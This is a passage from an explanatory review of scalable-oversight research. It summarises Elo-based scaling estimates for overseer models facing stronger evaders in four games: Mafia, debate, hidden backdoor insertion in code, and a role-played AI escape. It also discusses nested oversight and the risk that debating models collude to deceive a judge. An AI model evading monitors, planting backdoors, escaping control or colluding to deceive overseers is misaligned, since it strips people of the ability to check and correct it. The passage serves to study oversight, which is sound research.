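Some ways of catching today's models depend on the models being clumsy. The most successful participants in Recchia's first study caught the model contradicting itself, which wouldn't work on a system whose mistakes or lies are consistent. Debate is more promising. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller on the wider range of tasks that Kenton and colleagues used. In both findings, the judges were models.

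Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and rate both sides with the Elo system from chess:

*chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))*

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Each model has separate ratings for overseeing and evading, because it may be better at one than the other. The researchers related both ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. In their theory, a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and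 levels off once the model plays perfectly.

Language models played every role in the four games tested. The percentages are estimates for an overseer facing a model whose general capability score is 400 points higher than its own.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
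| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate adds less than two points. It looks much better than the rest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as inspectors because they were more likely to write a change that worked, not because they hid their changes better.

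The estimates already include **nested oversight**, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. This can help. For example, suppose an overseer beats a model of equal general ability 91% of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. Against a model 400 points more capable, the overseer wins half the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, each step succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. If the evader has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't seem to help.

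The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- A model that passes one check is trustworthy enough to carry out the next.
- The steps succeed or fail independently, so their chances can be multiplied.
- The straight lines continue beyond the models in the experiments.
- A model told to deceive behaves like one that does so for its own ends.

The first and last are hard to test, and the experiments covered only single steps, so the nested figures are extrapolations. A 9.4% success rate in a role-played escape is also weak evidence about whether a real system could get out. The study is more useful for comparing games, and it suggests looking for tasks where extra ability helps the overseer more than the evader.

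Debate seemed to be such a task, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. However, Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, and advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Recchia and colleagues also object that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. To find out whether debate keeps working, researchers would have to make the questions harder as the debaters improve, and check that the judges still can't answer them alone.
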